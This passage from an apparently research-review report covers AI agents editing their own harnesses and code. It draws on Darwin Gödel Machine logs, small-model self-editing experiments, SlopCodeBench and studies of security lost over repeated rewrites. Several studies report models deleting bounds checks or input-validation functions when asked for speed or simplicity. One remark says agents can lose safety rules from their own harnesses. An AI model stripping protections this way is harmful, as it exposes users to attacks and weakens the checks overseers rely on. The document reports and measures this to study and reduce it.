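He's test relies on the system picking the failed task at random. Suppose a parent fails 40 tasks, the system draws one of them for o1 to diagnose, and the child then solves 4 of the 40. If the edit had nothing to do with the drawn task, that task is as likely to be repaired as any of the other 39, so its chance is 4 in 40, or 10%. An edit aimed successfully at the drawn task would repair it more often than that. Adding up the percentages for all the edits gives the number of drawn tasks that chance alone would repair. An edit that is good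 or bad overall doesn't distort the result, because the comparison stays within the same child.

The logs contain six runs, three on each benchmark, with 145 edits that qualify for the test. These edits repaired 12 of the tasks that had prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. In the main SWE-bench run they repaired none of 23, compared with 2.8 expected by chance. Overall, the edits repaired 8.3% of the tasks that had prompted them and 11.6% of the parents' other failures. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points, so the shortfall may well be due to chance.

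The test could have missed a small effect. He calculates that it would have had a 96% chance of detecting a difference if the edits had repaired their own targets 10 points more often than other failures, and a 72% chance if the advantage had been 6 points. He also found no sign that the edits helped with other failures in the same programming language or software project. The method did detect such effects in He's controlled experiments with small models, where the editor saw the failed question and its answer.

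A likely explanation is how the DGM passes on information. The prompt asks o1 for a general improvement, and the parent agent that implements it is never shown the failure. Early in the main run, o1 responded to three different failures from two software projects with the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines. That proposal left out much of what was specific to each failure.

The edits may still have been useful despite this result, and o1 may have understood the failures. If one fault in the harness causes all of a parent's failures, fixing it helps the drawn task no more than the others. Whether an edit helped must therefore be judged by the change in score, since this test only measures whether the edit discriminated between causes of failure. Some failures may also be impossible to fix by editing the harness. In the main run, about 17% of an agent's failures had a visible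 sign of a harness problem, either an empty patch or an overflowing input. The rest could come from the language model or from harness faults that leave no such sign.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness to basing each edit on too little evidence. Many different faults could explain a single failed attempt, so the editor has to guess. Their own system can also show the editor two attempts by the same agent on different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. They prove that this narrows down the possible faults, but only for a simplified model in which an agent is a string of correct and incorrect bits.

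### Stagnation without an archive

The run without an archive comes closest to the toy model's assumption that an agent keeps every edit. Each working child replaced its parent, whatever its score. The system discarded only broken agents, then tried again from the last working one. Of the 80 attempts, 26 produced a working agent.

The run started at 20% and never passed 23.3%. It didn't collapse either, since an average change of +0.1 points per edit adds up to only a few points over 25 edits. Changes this small could all be noise, so the flat curve can be explained without a large early loss. This weakens the suggestion that a bad edit held back the later ones.

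The total score would follow such a curve if the edits did almost nothing, or if they repaired and broke tasks at rates that balance near 20%. In the toy model, that balance requires a breakage rate four times the repair rate, because the agent fails four times as many tasks as it solves.

He also used this run to estimate an upper limit on the average gain from an unselected edit. He simulated the run many times with different assumed gains per edit and checked how often the score stayed at or below 23.3%. If the true effects of the edits varied by about 2 points, an average gain of more than 0.45 points would have pushed the score above 23.3% in at least 95% of the simulations. If the effects didn't vary at all, the upper limit is 0.1 points.

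The run is a weak test of whether errors can ruin an agent, though. The score of an agent that solves 12 of 60 tasks can't fall far, and harmful edits would be much easier to see in one that solves 40. Zhang and colleagues did not start a run from a strong agent, so readers can't tell from the logs whether a strong agent would have declined without the archive.

### More working children

The clearest difference between self-editing and the fixed editor lies in how many edits left a working agent. By He's count, 49% of attempts in the main SWE-bench run did, compared with 33% when the starting agent wrote every edit. Zhang and colleagues' own figures, 51.3% and 32.5%, are nearly the same. The gap opened up over time:

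| SWE-bench run | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Agents edit themselves | 43% | 55% |
| Starting agent edits all others | 42% | 23% |

The two runs began at almost the same rate because the fixed editor and the self-editing agent started as the same program. As the agents changed, the fixed editor broke them more and more often. On Polyglot, the overall rates were 75% and 23%.

Combining both benchmarks, He estimated how viability depends on the parent's score. Each additional 10 points in the parent's score lowered the odds of a working child by about 60% with the fixed editor, but raised them by about a third with self-editing. He doesn't establish why. One untested explanation is that the starting agent could edit files only by overwriting them or through shell commands, which becomes riskier as the agents' code grows, while the evolved agents had better editing tools.

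Agents also edited themselves in the run without an archive, but only 32.5% of attempts there gave a working agent, so self-editing alone doesn't guarantee the higher rate. The agents in that run never got much better than the starting one. The three runs suggest that attempts are more likely to give a working agent when the agent edits itself and is already fairly good, though this rests on about 80 attempts per run.

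Zhang and colleagues' account therefore holds up in one respect, because the agents' edits were less likely to break them as the agents improved. But viability can't exceed 100%, so from a start of 43%, this kind of feedback can multiply the number of working children by at most 2.3.

### Compounding or selection

Among edits that left a working agent, He found no sign that better agents made better edits (the slope was −0.15, as reported in the first section). The average gain also fell by 2.1 points every 10 generations.

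These figures don't rule out compounding. A better parent has fewer failures left to repair and more successes to lose, so the gain per edit can shrink even while the agent's skill at editing grows. In the compounding version of the toy model, with a = 0.2, a breakage rate of 10% and a parent that solves 35% of its tasks, the slope is −0.04, which is well inside He's interval of −0.35 to +0.02. It would take many more logged edits to distinguish growing skill from shrinking room for improvement.

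His stronger argument is that the observed scores don't require compounding. In his simulation, each edit's effect comes from a distribution with an average of zero. The spread of the effects, the share of working children and the noise in the scores match what he measured in each run, and the simulation uses the DGM's rules for choosing parents and admitting children. He simulated each run 2,000 times and recorded the highest score each time.

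| SWE-bench run | Observed highest score | Median in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37% to 65% |
| Fixed editor | 39% | 44% | 31% to 59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23% to 27% |

Scores can rise in this simulation because agents whose edits happened to help are more likely to be picked in the lottery, and their children start from the higher score. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, five edits that are each one standard deviation better than average add 32 points, enough to take an agent from 20% to 52%. As many edits hurt as help, but the harmful ones mostly end up on branches that stop being picked. Without an archive, good and bad edits fall on the same line of descent and tend to cancel out.

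The simulation also gives a rough estimate of how much a single run's score depends on luck. The fixed editor's 39% and the 39.7% of the version that always continued from the best agent are both within the simulated range for the full system, so the advantage of self-editing on SWE-bench could be partly luck. The 23% scored without an archive is far below that range, so the evidence for the archive is much stronger than the evidence for self-editing. The Polyglot results count somewhat against this reading, since the three repeated runs there varied far less than the simulated SWE-bench runs, but three runs are a small sample.

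He states that the simulation shows selection is sufficient to produce these scores, not that it caused them. The simulation's inputs come from the same runs whose results it reproduces, so a good match is less impressive than a successful prediction. This applies especially to the run without an archive. He set the true effect of every edit in that run to zero, which almost automatically produces a nearly flat curve.

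The estimate of the noise is also uncertain because each agent was evaluated only once. It assumes that the main run was as noisy as the run without an archive. But pass-or-fail results vary most when an agent solves about half of its tasks, so noise was probably larger among the better agents of the main run. The true spread of that run's edits would then be smaller than 6.4 points, and selection would have had smaller real differences to act on. Evaluating each archived agent several times would settle this, at about $350 per agent for each repeat of the 60 tasks at 2025 prices.

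Both o1 and this version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also date from 2024, and a stronger editor might make edits that help on average, or that repair the failures that prompted them. Later results show that editing the harness can still help. Liu and colleagues report that their system raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model from 2026, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model. That is again the score of an agent picked from an archive, so it doesn't show whether the average edit by a newer model repairs more than it breaks.

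## Controlled experiments on single edits and eight-edit sequences

Besides analysing the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, He ran two controlled studies in which small open models revise their own instructions or helper code. In these studies the editor sees a failed task and its correct answer, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine the agent that wrote an edit never saw the failure that prompted it. Some of the agents in the studies also contain errors that He inserted on purpose.

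### The first study

The agent is Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. It answers 180 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, with 30 from each of six categories such as arithmetic, counting and causal judgement. The agent has a few lines of instructions on how to answer. The same model is also the editor that rewrites these lines, so the agent is modifying its own harness, though a very simple one.

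The experiment has two parents. The clean parent has instructions to reason briefly, end with a line that starts with "Answer:", and give the option letter for multiple-choice questions. It solves 79.4% of the questions. The other parent has the same instructions plus three harmful rules: round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, write counts in words, and answer navigation questions with "Returns" or "Does not return". The rounding rule cuts arithmetic accuracy from 80% to 27%. The number-words rule cuts counting accuracy from 90% to zero, because the scorer accepts only digits. The model does not follow the navigation rule. Overall, this parent solves 53.3% of the questions.

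For most edits, a program draws one of the parent's failures at random and shows the editor the question, the agent's response and the correct answer. The editor writes a short diagnosis and then a complete new set of instructions, which must be general. Every viable child answers all 180 questions. The unchanged parents had the same outcomes on all 180 questions when scored a second time, so differences between a parent and its child come from the edit.

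### Accurate repairs and lower scores

Edits to the clean instructions repaired the failure shown to the editor in 14 of 27 cases (51.9%), compared with 27.4% of the parent's other failures. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 to 42.6 percentage points, so these edits were more likely to repair the failure that prompted them than the other failures. One child's instructions contained a copy of the correct answer, but excluding that child hardly changes the result.

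The score still fell by 19.0 points on average, and only four of the 27 children beat their parent. The edits fixed about 10 of the parent's 37 failures (28%) and broke about 44 of its 143 correct answers (31%). Children did even worse when the editor wasn't shown a specific failure. They lost 38.4 points when it was given only the name of a weak category and 35.4 points when it was given no evidence, though this comes from only nine children.

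Edits to the parent with planted errors also repaired the failure shown more often than other failures (60.7% against 24.4%). The children scored 5.4 points higher than this parent on average, and 21 of 28 beat it. They repaired 25% of its 84 failures, a similar share to the clean parent's children, but broke a smaller share of its correct answers (11% of 96). Much of this difference in breakage comes from one line of the instructions.

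### One line on length and format

That line instructed the agent to keep its reasoning under 150 words and finish with "Answer:" and the answer. Edits to the clean instructions broke 1,201 answers. In 42% of these cases, the agent gave a different answer. In 30%, it reached the limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) before giving an answer. In 16%, it gave the answer in a format that the scorer did not accept, and in 12% it ended without an answer line.

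When the instructions contained harmful rules, the editor usually changed the rule it suspected and copied the length-and-format line word for word. The clean instructions had no harmful rule to change, and the editor usually rewrote everything.

| Parent | Length-and-format line | Children | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Kept | 9 | −4.9 points |
| Clean | Rewritten | 18 | −26.0 points |
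| Planted errors | Kept | 24 | +6.4 points |
| Planted errors | Rewritten | 4 | −0.4 points |

The editor decided whether to keep the line, so the two groups may also differ in other ways. For example, edits that kept the line may have made smaller changes elsewhere.

Part of the loss also came from strict scoring. The average loss on the clean instructions shrank from 19.0 to 14.7 points when He let the agent continue unfinished answers for up to 512 more tokens, and to 9.8 points when He also accepted answers in other formats. Whether the recovered points, about half the loss, count as damage depends on how people use the agent. For example, a program that reads only the final answer line would still fail on those outputs.

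Larger models show the same problem. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested three prompt optimizers, programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt to raise one score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions that required combining several documents. The new prompts led Haiku to reason at length before answering, and between 14% and 47% of its responses, depending on the optimizer, hit a 200-token limit before any answer appeared. Accuracy still rose by 21 to 34 points, so an acceptance rule based on accuracy would have kept these prompts. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens eliminated the missing answers. Most of the new prompts still contained the key words of the original format instruction, so protecting a line from edits doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep following it.

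### Harmful rules that survived

An editor can see the failure that a bad rule causes and still leave the rule in place. A rule counted as neutralised if the child repaired at least half of the failures it had caused. After a rounding failure, the editor identified the problem in five of six cases. It wrote that the agent had rounded without being asked to, and it restricted the rule accordingly. All five children repaired the failure.

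When the number-words rule caused a failure, none of the 12 resulting children neutralised the rule. In six cases the diagnosis was that the agent had disobeyed the rule, although the agent had followed it exactly and answered "five" where the scorer required "5". In two children, the rule was worded more firmly. The editor's prompt included an instruction to keep the rules on answer format, which might explain these results, but when He lifted that restriction for 11 of these failures, only one child neutralised the rule.

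The editor did not identify a rule as wrong in any of its diagnoses. A harmful rule that looks like a deliberate requirement could therefore persist for many generations, since the editor may attribute problems to the agent's behaviour instead. This experiment followed only single edits, so it did not measure how long such a rule would last.

### Shared and narrow causes

He offers a formula for when a repair is worth its breakage. Suppose a parent fails F of N tasks, and an edit repairs one cause that accounts for a share π of those failures. Each failure with that cause then has a chance s of being solved. The edit also fixes any failure by accident with probability r₀ and breaks any correct answer with probability b. The expected net score change is

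Δ = (F·[r₀ + (1 − r₀)·s·π] − b·(N − F)) / N

Suppose a parent fails 60 of 180 tasks, with r₀ and b both at 5% and s at 100%. If an edit fixes the cause of 20 failures, it repairs 22 tasks on average and breaks 6, so the score rises by 8.9 points. If it fixes the cause of only one failure, it repairs about 4 tasks and still breaks 6, so the score falls by 1.1 points even though the edit fixed what its editor intended. This narrower edit would raise the score only if the breakage rate were below 3.3%.

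The first study fits this pattern, although the two parents differed in more than their causes of failure. The average edit to the instructions with planted errors repaired about 21 questions and broke about 11, while the average edit to the clean instructions repaired about 10 and broke about 44. Breakage accounts for 33 of the 44 questions separating the two net results. The shared errors may also have reduced breakage by giving the editor something specific to change, so that it left the rest of the instructions alone, but the data can't separate this effect from the others.

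### The second study

In the second study, the editor could not change the line on length and format, because the harness added it to the instructions after each edit. The study set out its hypotheses and planned analysis before data collection, added a second model of similar size, Phi-4-mini, and measured results on 240 held-out questions. The editable instructions had seven parts, one general and one for each category. Only one error was planted this time, a rule to round to the nearest ten. It was the only one of ten candidate rules that did enough harm, because the models ignored rules that contradicted what they knew, such as treating a week as six days.

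With the answer format protected, Qwen3-4B's edits broke only 5% to 7% of the parent's correct answers. Edits to its clean instructions lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points, compared with 19.0 points in the first study. This supports the idea that the editable format caused much of the earlier damage, but the two studies also used different questions, layouts and numerical precision. Even with the format protected, Phi-4-mini's edits broke 13% to 17% of the parent's correct answers.

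The study also tested whether it matters which failure the editor is shown. Qwen3-4B repaired a given failure 20 percentage points more often when shown that failure than when shown another from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 6.7 points and could be due to chance.

However, more accurate repair did not produce a better agent. Averaged over the two parents, Qwen3-4B's complete rewrites gained 1.3 points on the held-out questions when the editor saw the failure to be repaired, 1.4 when it saw another from the same category, and 1.0 when it saw one from a different category. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They revised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet using deliberately wrong answers as feedback and found no significant loss of accuracy compared with using correct ones.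 They attribute this to revisions mostly adding general advice about format and method, and rarely a lesson from one question.

### A tool-using agent with bugs in its code

Another part of the second study tested edits to code instead of instructions. The agent answered questions about a made-up shop by writing short Python programs that called five helper functions, which the editor could change. The researcher planted bugs in three of these functions. One read only the first page of a customer's orders, another returned the subtotal instead of the amount paid, and the third left out the last day of a period. The bugs lowered the share of questions the agent solved from 59% to 35%.

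Even the clean agent passed dates to a function in the wrong form and compared dollars with cents. While these faults remained, the planted end-date bug changed no answers. Such a bug might show up only after an edit repaired the other faults, and an acceptance rule could then wrongly attribute the bug to that edit.

Failures of the same type usually had the same cause in this agent, so another failure of that type was as useful to the editor as the target itself. When the editor could rewrite the guide and all the helper functions, 186 of its 357 viable rewrites left the agent unchanged, which explains why these rewrites broke only 0.3% of correct answers. They gained 4.4 points when the editor was shown the target failure.

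Restricting edits to the relevant function (or to the guide, when no function was at fault) raised breakage to about 5%, but also raised the gain to 11.2 points. A program chose that function by checking which helper's correct version would change the result. A real editor would not have this information, so the larger gain reflects knowledge of the bug's location as well as the smaller edit. The clean agent gained 9.8 points from such edits, so faults nobody planted can also be shared and repairable.

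### Restricting and screening edits

Restricting an edit to one part of the instructions did not make it reliably safer. The restriction reduced breakage by 0.6 points for Qwen3-4B, a difference that trivial changes in prompt spacing could produce, and increased it by 2.4 points for Phi-4-mini. It was most useful for showing the model where to look. When Qwen3-4B saw a failure from an unrelated category but could change only the arithmetic part, its edits repaired 65% of the held-out failures caused by the rounding rule, compared with 8% when it had the same feedback but could rewrite all the instructions.

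He then had the editor itself choose which part to edit, and tested this with and without screening for regressions. Screening allows up to three attempts and keeps the first child that scores no lower than its parent on 180 separate validation questions. The table gives the change in held-out accuracy, in points, averaged across both parents.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite everything | +1.2 | +2.4 |
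| Rewrite everything, with screening | +1.9 | +3.7 |
| Edit a random part outside the failure's category | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Edit the part the editor chose | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Edit the part the editor chose, with screening | +3.7 | +3.2 |

Letting the editor choose helped Qwen3-4B, and the gain came from the parent with the rounding rule. Screening mattered more for Phi-4-mini, where it cut breakage from 15.0% to 7.9% for edits to one part and from 14.0% to 9.6% for complete rewrites, but none of the planned comparisons between methods showed a clear difference for that model. Screening removes the worst edits but does not make the editor write better ones, and it did not prevent small losses on Qwen3-4B's clean instructions, where every method ended between 0.3 and 1.2 points below the parent.

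Another approach is to give the editor a report of what its last edit broke. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tried this with GPT-5 revising prompts for GPT-4o-mini on a legal classification task. An average of 3.1 answers changed between right and wrong per round with the reports, and 5.2 without them. The net gain per round was about the same, and held-out accuracy fell by more than five points either way. The test covered one task with five runs per condition, so it is weak evidence on whether such reports would help elsewhere.

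### Eight edits in a row

The last experiment let Qwen3-4B edit its instructions eight times in sequence. At each step, a program drew one of the current agent's failures, the editor wrote a child, and the child replaced its parent if it scored at least as high on validation. The loop ran eight times for each starting parent with complete rewrites and eight times with edits to one part. For comparison, GEPA, one of the prompt optimizers that Han and Kim tested, ran four times per starting parent with the same budget.

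| Procedure | Parent with the rounding rule | Clean parent |
|---|---|---|
| Eight complete rewrites | +14.5 points | +0.4 points |
| Eight edits to one part | +13.3 points | +0.6 points |
| GEPA | +14.4 points | −0.3 points |

All three procedures gained by removing the rounding rule, and the size of the gain suggests that they achieved little else. The rule had cut arithmetic accuracy by 80 points on the diagnostic questions. Arithmetic makes up a sixth of the questions, so removing the rule should add about 13 points overall. On the clean instructions, which had no known shared error, eight edits produced almost no gain. The advantage of editing one part, seen after a single edit, had also disappeared after eight.

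Performance did not collapse on average, most likely because of the acceptance rule. The loops kept only 43% of complete rewrites and 38% of edits to one part, so a harmful edit usually wasted one attempt and was not carried into later versions. In the first study, edits repaired 28% of the failures and broke 31% of the successes. If an agent started at 79.4% and kept every edit, the toy model predicts that these rates would lower its score to 61% after one edit and 47% after eight. The real decline would probably be smaller, since an editor can delete the format line only once.

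He did not run the eight-step loop without the rule, so the rule's effect remains an inference. *STEVE* (2026) provides some evidence that decline can happen. It reports that prompts revised over many rounds on hard examples alone improved at first and then got worse, which the paper attributes to overfitting. The rule in He's loops only compared two scores, without the statistical guarantees of more formal acceptance rules.

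### Larger editors

Both of He's models have about 4 billion parameters, the planted errors are artificial, and most of the edits changed instructions instead of code. A stronger editor might break less, but using a larger model doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. Mitra and Mahmud found that when GPT-5 revised prompts for GPT-4o-mini over at most three rounds, the final prompts corrected the answers to 31 of 393 general-knowledge questions but made 23 correct answers wrong.

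Large models can also do harm when they edit code. In *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), several models each read ten failures of a 9-billion-parameter agent and wrote one patch to its harness for each of three benchmarks. Qwen3.5-397B is about a hundred times larger than He's editors, but its patches lowered the agent's success rate on 1,270 held-out tasks by an average of 4.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's patches lowered it by 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

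In a separate test on simulated household tasks, Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote 39 valid patches, of which 21 lowered the agent's success and 12 raised it. The worst patch reduced the number of successes in a batch of ten tasks from seven to zero. It forced the agent to put down the first of two objects before collecting the second, overriding decisions the agent had previously made correctly.

Shao and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter editor by rewarding it for the change in success that its patches produced. In the held-out test, its patches raised success by 8.9 points, more than those of the two much larger editors, so learning from the results of earlier edits helped more than greater size did.

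## SlopCodeBench: agents that keep extending code they wrote

Errors can also build up in an ordinary program that an agent keeps extending while its model and harness stay the same. Although this isn't self-modification, each design decision likewise constrains the agent's next edit. For example, if the agent writes a code-search tool that assumes every file is in Python, it must rewrite the tool or work around that assumption when users want to search JavaScript. The fixed editor's falling viability in the Darwin Gödel Machine suggests that harnesses can also become harder to edit as they change. An ordinary program is simpler to study in one respect, because the editor never changes and any decline must come from the program or from harder requirements.

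### How the benchmark works

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight steps called checkpoints, 196 in all. The agent writes a program from scratch for the first checkpoint. At each later checkpoint it receives new requirements and its own program, but no record of its earlier conversation, so it has to figure out how the program works from the code. In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool. The first version searches the text of Python files, and later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, search by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java.

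The requirements describe only what the program should do with a given input. The agent chooses its own functions and data structures and never sees the tests. The benchmark has no acceptance rule or rollback, so the agent builds each version on the previous one, however bad that one is.

Orlanski and colleagues report three measures of correctness for each checkpoint:

- Strict: the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints.
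- Isolated: it passes every test of the new requirements.
- Core: it passes the tests of behaviour that the new requirements state or show explicitly.

### Structural erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of branches. If SLOC is the number of lines of source code in a function, then

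mass = CC × √SLOC

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. It rises when an agent adds each new feature as another branch of a large function:

```python
def find_matches(rule, text):
    if rule.kind == "exact":
        ...
    elif rule.kind == "regex":
        ...
    elif rule.kind == "pattern":  # added later
        ...
```

Suppose a large function has a CC of 12 and 100 lines, so its mass is 120. Ten small functions, each with a CC of 3 and 16 lines, also have a combined mass of 120, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds three branches and 21 lines to the large function, its mass rises to 165 and erosion rises to 58%. If the agent instead puts the three branches in a new function of 25 lines, erosion falls to 46%.

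Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Two of the patterns match the first of these loops, one for counting through positions instead of items and one for splitting a comparison in two:

```python
for i in range(len(prices)):
    if low < prices[i] and prices[i] < high:
        kept.append(prices[i])

for price in prices:
    if low < price < high:
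        kept.append(price)
```

Both loops do the same thing. Orlanski and colleagues based some of the patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so this part of the measure may be biased against agents. The count of duplicate lines doesn't have that problem.

### Correctness and cost

None of the 15 models Orlanski and colleagues tested passed all the checkpoints of even one problem. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, has a leaderboard on its *SlopCode Bench* page that adds results for newer models. The table shows a selection of results, with the newer models in the last five rows.

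| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | $1.51 | 49% | 32% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | $0.74 | 76% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | $2.17 | 76% | 48% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | $0.34 | 73% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | $3.87 | 56% | 16% |
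| GPT-6 Sol, medium effort | 15.3% | 25.5% | 67.9% | $1.25 | 79% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | $3.84 | 66% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | $0.99 | 70% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | $7.91 | 47% | 24% |

The newer models raised the best strict result only from 29 checkpoints to 32. But under the strict measure, one failed test fails the checkpoint and an unrepaired fault counts again at every later checkpoint, so a nearly correct program can fail. In a post on an earlier, 20-problem version of the benchmark, Orlanski reports that GPT-5.3 Codex finished one eight-checkpoint problem with 554 of 557 tests passed.

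Even the more lenient measures fell as the problems went on. Across the models in the paper, the core pass rate dropped from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. The ratio of core to isolated passes rose from 2.5 to 5.4, which implies the isolated rate fell from about 26% to 7%. The average cost per checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2, even though the agents were changing a smaller share of their code. Harder requirements probably explain some of this decline, and an agent also has to read more as its program grows.

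### The growth of untidy code

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs on individual problems, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a CC of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, it had replaced the library with its own code, in which seven options each had a nearly identical pair of branches. The function had grown to 240 lines, and its CC had risen from 13 to 92.

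Most of the growth in verbosity came from copying. Duplication rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python repositories written mainly by people, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. On average, agent code was 2.0 times as eroded (68% against 34%) and 2.3 times as verbose (44% against 19%). The repositories' popularity made little difference. Erosion grew about five times as fast in agent code, rising 2.6 percentage points per checkpoint, compared with 0.5 points between sampled commits (saved changes) in the human projects.

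The comparison of growth rates is rough, since a checkpoint adds a set of features, whereas a commit can be any size and the researchers sampled at most 30 from each project's history. The difference in level is harder to dismiss, because only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. Newer models may be closing part of the gap. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity of 16% is below the human average, but its erosion of 56% is still well above the human average for erosion.

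### Prompts for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues gave three GPT models two other prompts. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as very long functions and needless checks. The other asked for a plan before any code and a clean-up afterwards. At the first checkpoint, these prompts cut erosion by up to 62.3% and verbosity by up to 34.8%. After that, the code generally got worse at about the same rate as it did without them. Only GPT-5.4 with the list of bad habits produced code that improved between the first and last checkpoints.

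The cleaner code was no more correct. With the prompt listing bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but its strict rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Averaged over the three models, the strict rate fell by 2.4 points with this prompt and by 3.6 points with the planning prompt, while the cost per checkpoint rose by 12.1%. Each model was run once per prompt, so the loss of correctness is uncertain, but there is no sign of a gain.

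### Mistakes that later versions inherit

In a post, Orlanski traces how a single decision affected later versions. In one problem, the agent builds a server that runs commands and returns their results. At the third checkpoint, users can send structured data for the server to save as files. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote code that rejected single values, such as a number, as the contents of JSON files, whereas GPT-5.3 Codex's code accepted them. Opus passed 93 of 103 tests and Codex passed 100. Two checkpoints later the gap was still seven tests, with Opus passing 177 of 187 and Codex 184.

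Later versions of Opus's code kept the mistake, but it didn't cause new tests to fail. This resembles plain accumulation more than compounding, though it is only one case. But the mistake became harder to correct, because the agent had built three checkpoints of input handling around it. Orlanski judges that going back to the second checkpoint would have taken less work than repairing the code, but did not measure this.

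Agents also broke behaviour that had worked. In a problem about scheduled backups, GPT-5.3 Codex added a check that every backup had a valid destination. The new requirements called for this check, but older schedules had no destination field, so 28 tests from the first two checkpoints failed. Rerunning the old tests before accepting the change would have caught this.

### Why behavioural tests leave structure unprotected

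A test compares a program's output with the expected output for a particular input. A tidy program and a tangled one can produce the same output, so an acceptance rule based on tests accepts both if that output is correct. Opus 4.6, for example, put four copies of the same sorting routine in one program. The copies don't affect the test results until a later edit has to change the routine and the agent misses a copy.

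*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a related weakness on 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, such as joining or grouping tables in a database, while held-out tests combined the same features. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but some of the resulting programs failed many of the held-out ones because features that worked separately didn't share data correctly.

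The worst gaps between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the task's lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Keeping the version with the best visible score didn't reliably help, and for OpenAI's Codex agent it produced the largest gap of the three search methods tested. Held-out tests can therefore expose some structural faults, but only when they use the program in a way that depends on the faulty part.

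### Security lost through repeated refinement

Security checks are especially easy to lose because a check that blocks attacks often has no effect on the normal inputs that tests contain. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten C and Java programs in which scanners and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o rewrote each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, producing 400 versions. Nobody reviewed or rejected a version before the next rewrite.

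The researchers found an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities per program in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7, and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds. In one sequence, GPT-4o was supposed to make a memory function faster. In the first round, it removed the bounds checks, which stop a program from accessing memory outside the intended area. By the seventh, it had written a memory manager that used memory after releasing it.

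*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on 24 short Python and Java programs, each with its own test suite. GPT-4o again rewrote each program ten times in succession under each of four kinds of prompt, which gave 96 sequences. In 43.7% of the sequences, Semgrep, a scanner that searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it, reported more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start.

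| What the prompt asked for | Vulnerabilities found by Shukla and colleagues | Sequences that got worse in the test by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Better performance | 124 | 38.2% |
| General improvement | 67 | 44.5% |
| Better security | 38 | 28.6% |

The four rates in the last column average 41.0%, which differs from the overall figure, though the two should match if each prompt had the same number of sequences. The exact numbers therefore need some caution, but both studies found the most harm from requests for features and the least from requests for security. Asking for security still did not prevent harm. Shukla and colleagues found that only 27% of the rounds with such a prompt produced a net improvement in security. Most of those were among the first three rounds, and later rounds cancelled the gains.

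When Chen and colleagues counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, 10.5% of sequences got worse with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The 43.7% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also includes minor vulnerabilities, so comparing it with these rates doesn't show how much newer models have improved.

### Deleted validation that a scanner missed

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asked for simpler code, and the model deleted the function `validate_user_input` from a program that queried a database. The queries still kept user input separate from the database commands, a standard defence against attacks through the input, and neither Semgrep nor CodeQL, another scanner, reported a new vulnerability. But the program had lost one of its two layers of protection, so a later edit that weakened the other would leave it exposed. Agents can lose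 overlapping safety rules from their own harnesses in a similar way.

A scanner flags code that matches a dangerous pattern, so it can easily miss the removal of a useful check. To estimate how often this happened, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 count hidden security defects in the first and last versions. They compared several acceptance rules, using GPT-5-Nano to write the edits.

| Acceptance rule | Sequences with more hidden defects at the end |
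|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
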